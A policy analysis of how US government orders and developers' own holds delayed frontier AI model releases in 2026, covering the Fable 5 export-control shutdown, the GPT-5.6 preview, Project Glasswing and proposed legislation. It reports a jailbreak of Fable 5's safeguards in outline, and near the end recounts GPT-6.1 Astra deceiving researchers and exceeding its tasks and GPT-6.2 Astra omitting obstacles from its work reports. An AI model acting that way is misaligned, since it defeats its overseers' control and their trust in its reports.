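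A developer that disagrees with a decision has no published way to appeal it. De Mooy argues that the developer should at least get a written explanation, with narrow redactions for national security, and a hearing before a different authority. She points out that companies already have such rights in pharmaceuticals, aviation and export control.

### The testing centre stops publishing

The public used to learn something about the dangers of particular models from CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, but that has largely ended. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public assessments. Congress began to ask why in August. On 8 November, the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described a "tiny" division that had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

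The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also acting director. Other staff have left too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

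The centre's missing reports matter more to the question of delay than who it reports to, because the centre could have used them to compare withheld models with those already on sale. The government publishes the results of its car crash tests, the Associated Press notes, so buyers can compare cars. With AI, the public mostly has to rely on tests by the developer and by evaluators the developer gives access to. The centre's small budget could also slow reviews if the NSA needs its help, but the government hasn't explained how the two divide the work.

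### Reasons for secrecy, and who objects

A published benchmark would help attackers, and it would also stop working. Public benchmarks usually lose their value because developers train on the questions, which raises scores faster than ability. With this benchmark, developers would instead be tempted to lower their scores, since a low score spares them a review. A company that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them and leave its other hacking skills untouched. Developers also want confidentiality to protect their trade secrets, and few would volunteer an unreleased model without it. De Mooy, who wants the framework published, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified.

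These are good reasons to hide the test, but they don't apply to the time limits or the rules for choosing partners. De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades the US government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels at which controls applied, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A manufacturer could measure its product and know whether the controls covered it.

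The nearest equivalent for AI would be a threshold in training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. American proposals have set it at 10²⁶ operations. De Mooy treats such a threshold as a way to choose which models to examine, and considers it a poor measure of danger. If algorithms became three times as efficient, a developer could match the capability of today's 10²⁶ model with a third of the compute and fall below the threshold. A small amount of additional training can also give a finished model dangerous skills while adding little to the total. An official defending the present arrangement could fairly say that a secret test of a model's abilities is harder to evade than a public compute threshold.

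Stan reports that a coalition from left and right has asked for the framework to be made public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". De Mooy warns that official discretion rests on relationships and, too often, on politics. Secrecy makes that suspicion hard to dispel, because nobody can compare how officials treated two similar models.

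Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter and more enforceable rules, complained that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety purely as a national security matter draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

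By Nolan's account, the framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Their makers might benefit from avoiding review, but smaller developers that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The gap also weakens the security case for the framework, because it excludes the models Washington worries about most, which are Chinese open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

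### Does the secrecy itself cause delay?

Secrecy could slow a release if a developer had to guess at the rules. Companies told Axios that they wanted to know early whether a model in development was likely to fall under the framework. A cautious company that couldn't predict this might submit a model that didn't need review, or keep a month free in its schedule for a possible review.

But the companies most likely to build a covered frontier model attended the briefing, so they already know what the framework contains. Publishing it wouldn't give them definitions that officials haven't written. If these companies are losing time, vague rules are a more likely cause than secret ones. Smaller companies don't know what the framework contains, though probably few of them have a model that would cross the NSA's threshold.

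Secrecy mainly prevents outsiders from measuring a delay. Suppose a company submits a model on 1 September, finishes its own safeguards on the 25th and hears from the government on the 30th. The review has delayed the company by five days. An outsider who sees only a launch in October could estimate the government's delay at anything from zero to a month. The company may be happy to let officials take the blame for its own lateness, and officials can deny causing any delay.

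De Mooy proposes that the government publish unclassified figures every year on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and what the outcome was. Readers could use these figures to work out the longest delay the review itself could have caused, though not when the company would otherwise have launched. An attacker would learn nothing from them about how to break into a computer.

### What Congress might do instead

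Several bills would replace the voluntary arrangement with law. They differ on whether the government should review a model before it is released, or whether developers should be free to sell it until someone shows that it is dangerous. The table compares the two main proposals with the order and with a bill that would apply only after release.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | If the government does nothing | Dangers covered |
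|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody, under the order itself | The developer releases when it likes | Cyberattacks |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through recommendations that the developer must generally carry out | The developer may release once the 30-day period, or 60 with an extension, has passed | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The developer releases when it likes | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control, above a high threshold of harm |
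| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Department | The model stays on sale | Incidents outside structured testing |

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained on the day of the June order that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA their models, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model and could extend that by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

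That last rule is close to the default De Mooy asks for. It would stop an overworked or obstinate reviewer from holding a model indefinitely. But it wouldn't limit the time a developer needs to carry out the NSA's recommendations, which could be much longer than 60 days. The NSA would also review a model again after any substantial modification. A company that made three in a year could spend up to 180 days under review, though its customers could presumably keep using the older version.

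Anthropic's draft bill has no waiting period. Baker Botts describes its blocking threshold and court procedure. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that companies could pay these evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. It also reports that no other federal agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. This limit on other agencies would rule out another order like the one against Fable 5.

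Safety advocates objected that the draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Some were "viscerally angry", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), and by 20 October Anthropic had promised changes. The advocates' worry is reasonable, because a developer could publish a model's weights before a judge had heard the case. But a court case normally produces dated filings and stated reasons, so even if the judge sealed the technical evidence, the public would probably learn that the government had tried to stop a model, and when.

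The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, could take a model off the market but would not delay a launch. It covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, but that the bill does not cover tests or unreleased models.

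The FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would also let the government halt dangerous deployments, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge, not the national security apparatus, so that the public can question decisions. She and Obernolte have not yet agreed on how far federal rules should override state law, and she may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has drafted another bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar.

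Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will probably press for legislation on frontier models, but Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that both parties are interested in legislating and predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### The European Union's powers

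The EU's AI Act shows that a government can publish its rules for restricting models, so that developers know in advance who can stop a model and on what grounds. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need approval before release. Under Article 92, the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but must state its legal basis and reasons. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also protects trade secrets, so the public might learn that the Commission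 had restricted a model but not see all the evidence.

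## Two releases the US government held back

In June 2026 the US government kept two frontier models from the public. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for about 19 days with an export-control order. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which reached the public 13 days after its preview began. Neither action relied on Executive Order 14409, which gives nobody the power to block a release. Officials have published no tests of either model, so most of the evidence comes from the companies and unnamed sources.

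### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations find and patch flaws in their software. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

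Some officials were already unhappy, though. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China.

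The immediate trigger came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about another matter, and the officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

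Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, but was given no details. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic could hardly have fixed it that afternoon, because it later needed more than two weeks to produce a fix that officials accepted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

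### Why an order about foreigners shut everyone out

Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, without an individual licence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account of the letter. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". For example, giving either model to a German engineer visiting San Francisco would count as exporting it to Germany.

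To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of everyone using Fable 5 in real time, and it had no reliable way to do so. Checking was even harder for business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that companies build models into coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents, so a request from an American firm's account may start with an employee abroad. The order took effect at once, covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic therefore switched the models off for everyone.

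Lutnick seems to have intended the models to go offline. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called him after reading the letter and realising that they would have to, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is right, the government used a rule about foreigners to recall a product from Americans as well.

### Is using a model an export?

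Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office, can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds he gave. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported attack skills give this worry a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner in every country.

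A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable 5 customer doesn't obviously receive either. The customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the server. BIS wrote in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have it.

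Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and others do this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the existing rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a programmer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If the chance of reconstruction doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

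The argument is weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since that access probably is a release. For ordinary customers, the order looks legally doubtful. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

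Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the emerging-technology statute (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked for the technical evidence, the comparison with other models and the conditions for restoring access. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). If courts accepted both Kessler's view of the procedure and the department's view of access, BIS could shut down almost any American model overnight.

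### How much the jailbreak proved

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

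Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. More than 100 security researchers publicly objected to the ban. Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose Moussouris to read the report, so neither the tests nor her assessment is neutral evidence. But Amazon and the government could have repeated the comparison and easily exposed a false claim.

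Anthropic set its safety classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, as a buffer around the dangerous ones. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore get answers only to requests in that buffer, and Anthropic says this is what Amazon found. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be far more serious, but nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June.

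Officials were worried about more than the behaviour Amazon had demonstrated. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards, so officials could reasonably have taken a small flaw in those safeguards as a sign of larger ones.

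The government may also have feared that someone had already used the jailbreak. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using it. Nolan notes that it was unclear what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call.

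Anthropic's comparison suggests that the jailbreak itself gave an attacker almost no extra help, but it can't show how much a better jailbreak would have helped. The risk of a better one already existed on 9 June, when officials raised no objection to the launch, and they learned little more about it from Amazon's report. Anthropic could not have removed that risk entirely, because security experts told Herrera and Nolan that all current models can be jailbroken in some way.

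### What changed before access returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first round of talks ended without a deal. The official who spoke to Axios said the NSA and CAISI, as the Commerce Department's testing centre was then called, judged the company's first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests.

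Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). For the next few days, the listed organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public couldn't use the version with more. That makes sense if the worry is unknown users, but it also meant the government was choosing Anthropic's customers.

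The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Some Mythos 5 users waited longer because Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's other partners, including those abroad.

Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Lutnick based the decision on promises from Anthropic as well as a new evaluation of the risk. Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. It also offered officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Promises about future models don't make Fable 5 any safer, so the government seems to have used the hold to win concessions as well as a fix. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks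 its promises or circumstances change.

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Safeguards can be strong overall and still have the flaw that Amazon found. But if the government's own testers rated the original version so highly, it is harder to see why officials had to recall it completely while Anthropic worked on one flaw.

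### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI received a request instead of an order. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* summarises a report by The Information that the request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview, and that he hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI had already shared this plan with senior officials when Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. Altman had good reason to take the warning seriously, because Lutnick had switched off a competitor's best model less than two weeks earlier.

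The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations. OpenAI didn't name them or say what kinds of organisations they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers", TechCentral reported. OpenAI began expanding the preview worldwide on 7 July and released the models to the public on 9 July.

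Only part of what happened in those 13 days is public. Altman told CNBC that US officials had tested the model and flagged concerns, and that OpenAI "made many changes" as a result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making ‘many changes’* reports the remark but doesn't detail the concerns or the changes. During the preview, OpenAI's outside experts kept trying to break the safeguards. The company also wanted to learn from its partners whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work such as debugging and defensive testing.

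OpenAI had probably done most of its automated testing before the preview began, because its safety reports for the preview and the public release give the same figure for computing time spent on automated attacks. The preview mainly added time for human testers and government evaluators. If their work led OpenAI to close a serious gap in the safeguards, the hold prevented a flawed release. If most of the changes just reduced needless refusals, OpenAI could have made them after launch. Altman's remark is consistent with either possibility.

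### The two holds compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | National security, with no details in the order | No published government reason; OpenAI cited the request and its own uncertainty about the model |
| Legal basis | Export-control law, on a disputed reading | None; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Deadline | None; "until further notice" | None; OpenAI expected a few weeks |
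| Finding that changed the product | A jailbreak, which led to a new classifier | Undisclosed concerns, which led to "many changes" |
| Comparable model already public | Yes for what the jailbreak revealed, no for the underlying model | Probably yes for Terra; for Sol, not until Fable 5 returned |

The case for holding back GPT-5.6 was not equally strong for all three of its models. OpenAI said that Terra, the middle model, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Withholding Terra would protect people only if it was notably better than GPT-5.5 at hacking in particular. That is possible, since OpenAI reported strong improvements in cyber abilities for all three models when they spend longer reasoning.

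Sol, the flagship, was a more plausible candidate for review. OpenAI found it competitive with Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld in April, on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. An administration official had told a reporter on 13 June that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government. This was not a published rule, but it gave OpenAI some warning. Once Fable 5 was back on 1 July, the public had a model with Mythos-level abilities behind safeguards. Holding Sol back for another eight days made sense only if officials trusted OpenAI's safeguards less than Anthropic's new ones, or had not finished checking them.

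OpenAI's consent was also less free than it appears in the table. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily. A developer that turns down a request risks getting an order instead.

The Fable order was worse for users than the request to OpenAI because it took away a product they already relied on. Its legal basis was also doubtful. But it left a much better public record, because journalists obtained the letter, a customer sued, members of Congress asked questions, and Anthropic published a comparison with other models. Outsiders can check very little about the request to OpenAI.

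### Did developers slow down afterwards?

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) quotes Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute think tank, who argues that arbitrary and unexplained export controls will make companies "slow-walk new models". He points out that all software has flaws, so a developer that doesn't know which flaw will lead to an export order can't protect itself by fixing the important ones. It may test for longer than safety requires, or wait to see how the government responds to a competitor's release.

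GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for his view. Two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI accepted a procedure it disliked, and someone familiar with that order had predicted to Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House". But officials had asked OpenAI directly, so its compliance shows that a government request now carries great weight, not that a developer would slow down on its own out of fear.

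Companies kept releasing models in the weeks that followed. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, as the controls ended, and Meta released the image generator Muse Image on 7 July and the coding model Muse Spark 1.1 a day later. These launches are weak evidence against Chilson's argument, because the companies had presumably done most of the work before June, and officials had said they were concerned only with models at the level of Mythos.

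The later delays to frontier models don't clearly support him either. OpenAI paused training in August and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, and both cited their own security concerns. A company that feared another order might not admit it, but OpenAI also launched Astra in September, within days of giving it the most dangerous cyber rating in its own framework. A company too frightened to release models would be unlikely to do that. So far, there is good evidence that the government delayed the two models it acted on, but little evidence that fear of another order delayed others.

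Anthropic has promised to let the government test its models before release. This may slow its future launches more than fear of superintelligence does, unless officials can test a model while the company is still doing its own checks.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, worries instead that developers will become less open with the government. Anthropic has promised to share more, but it made that promise while its best models were offline. Other companies have seen that reporting one narrow flaw to the Treasury Secretary led to a worldwide shutdown the next day, and some may report the next flaw only to the developer.

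## Releases that developers held back themselves

Developers also delayed models in 2026 without a government order. Most of these holds lasted weeks: 13 days for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, probably about a month for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and nine weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic held Mythos back so that defenders could repair software before attackers had a similar tool, which only partly worked. Some large companies fixed hundreds of flaws, but open-source maintainers had fixed few of those reported to them by the time a comparable model went on sale.

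### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI set the precedent on 14 February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). That month it published a small version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse them. The full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November, nine months after the announcement.

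By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Other developers then released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. In its last months, the hold was mostly practice for future releases, because anyone who wanted a large text generator could get one elsewhere.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI hadn't found anyone doing so. It admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. The apparent lack of misuse could mean that the caution worked or the model was too weak to be worth misusing. Since larger models were already public by then, weakness seems the better explanation.

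Critics at the time objected mainly to how OpenAI had presented the danger. The digital-rights group EFF warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

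### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public. Anthropic expected the model's hacking skills to spread soon, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely. It gave the model to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations through Project Glasswing. On 2 June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

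Researchers without access could hardly judge whether the fear was justified. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Nature that Mythos seemed to be a "big deal". Nature also mentions reports that some people had used the model without authorisation despite the restriction.

The hold ended on 9 June, after 63 days, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards a public release would need, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. Anthropic seems to have solved this by giving up some precision, since Fable 5's classifiers also blocked many harmless requests. If Anthropic could have built these less precise classifiers sooner, it could perhaps have ended the hold sooner.

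### What defenders did with the head start

Glasswing's partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

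Better figures are available for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic had Mythos scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 of these serious ones and confirmed 1,587, but agreed with the model's severity rating for only 1,094. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published two days before Fable 5 went on sale, put the totals at 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed, or 6%.

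The head start was short by software industry standards. By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the maintainer 90 days before making it public. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on 7 April, that period would have ended on 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5's launch. Maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious bug, but people first had to verify each report. Some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down.

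Maintainers didn't catch up over the summer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings after nearly five months. Roughly 2,500 had reached maintainers. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. If the dashboard is right, maintainers fixed about 320 flaws in the three months after early June, or a little over 100 a month. At that pace, they would need another year and a half to deal with the reports they already had. Withholding Mythos for another month would have allowed perhaps 100 more open-source repairs.

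Garrity also found that Claude tends to overstate how serious flaws are. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger lists as fixed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but he took these counts from Anthropic's records. These counts make the backlog less alarming. They also slightly weaken the case for the hold, because Anthropic had used the number of serious flaws to show how dangerous the model was.

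Customers with a weaker, public model repaired software faster. In the first three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans customers' code and suggests fixes, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic explains that companies can fix their own code at once, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slow disclosure process. This is a good argument for wide access, since any new user who owns some code can also repair it. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan rejects both unrestricted release and confining the best cyber abilities to a few selected organisations.

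Defenders had not finished preparing when developers released comparable models with safeguards. Fable 5 came out in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated competitive with Mythos Preview, followed on 9 July. But attackers have to get past the safeguards on those models, so the more important deadline for defenders is the release of an equally capable model without any. Anthropic estimated on 2 June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. That would give defenders until some time between December 2026 and June 2027. Large companies may well be ready by then, but much open-source software probably won't be.

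### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began holding back GPT-6 Astra during development. On 7 August it warned that the model might be rated Critical, which meant slower development and more testing before any release. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The decision therefore seems to have been OpenAI's own, although two months earlier it had seen what could happen to a model that worried officials.

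OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that it had used the time to train Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and to build monitors that can stop the model mid-task. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to organisations in its Daybreak programme on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI planned to extend advanced security work from its first testers to more defenders through an access tier called Daybreak Blue.

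The rollout began 27 days after the August warning, but it is unclear when OpenAI would otherwise have released the model. The delay may have been shorter than 27 days, since the model was still in development when OpenAI issued the warning. It may have been longer, because OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training after the Hugging Face breach in July.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users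 what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Customers therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to launch the cancelled version. The delay affected them less than the loss of Fable 5 in June, because GPT-6 Astra was already available.

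OpenAI doesn't seem to have fully solved the problem in the new model. GPT-6.2 Astra leaves obstacles out of its reports on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra, and it resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals, said it was investigating the omissions, and released it. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to launch GPT-6.2, since Anthropic's stock-market debut was days away. Knowing whether OpenAI met its earlier standard or lowered it would require comparing the test results of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

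OpenAI also restricted the new model's cyber functions more tightly than before. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company describes it as the model "for your hardest projects", but Infobae reports that OpenAI concedes it is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Defenders with ordinary accounts may therefore prefer the older model.

### Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse

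Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September without giving a date for public release. It first gave access to selected cybersecurity partners through Fairwind, a programme that vets organisations and forbids them to share or resell their access (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). Google kept testing the model in the meantime. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

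The "consumers" who got access were paying users. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that people on the free plan still could not use it, though by then the obstacle was the price. The wait was 13 days, the same as for GPT-5.6, whose delay the government had requested. Google also gave the model to trusted partners before the public, the sequence envisaged in Executive Order 14409, so officials may have had some influence here too.

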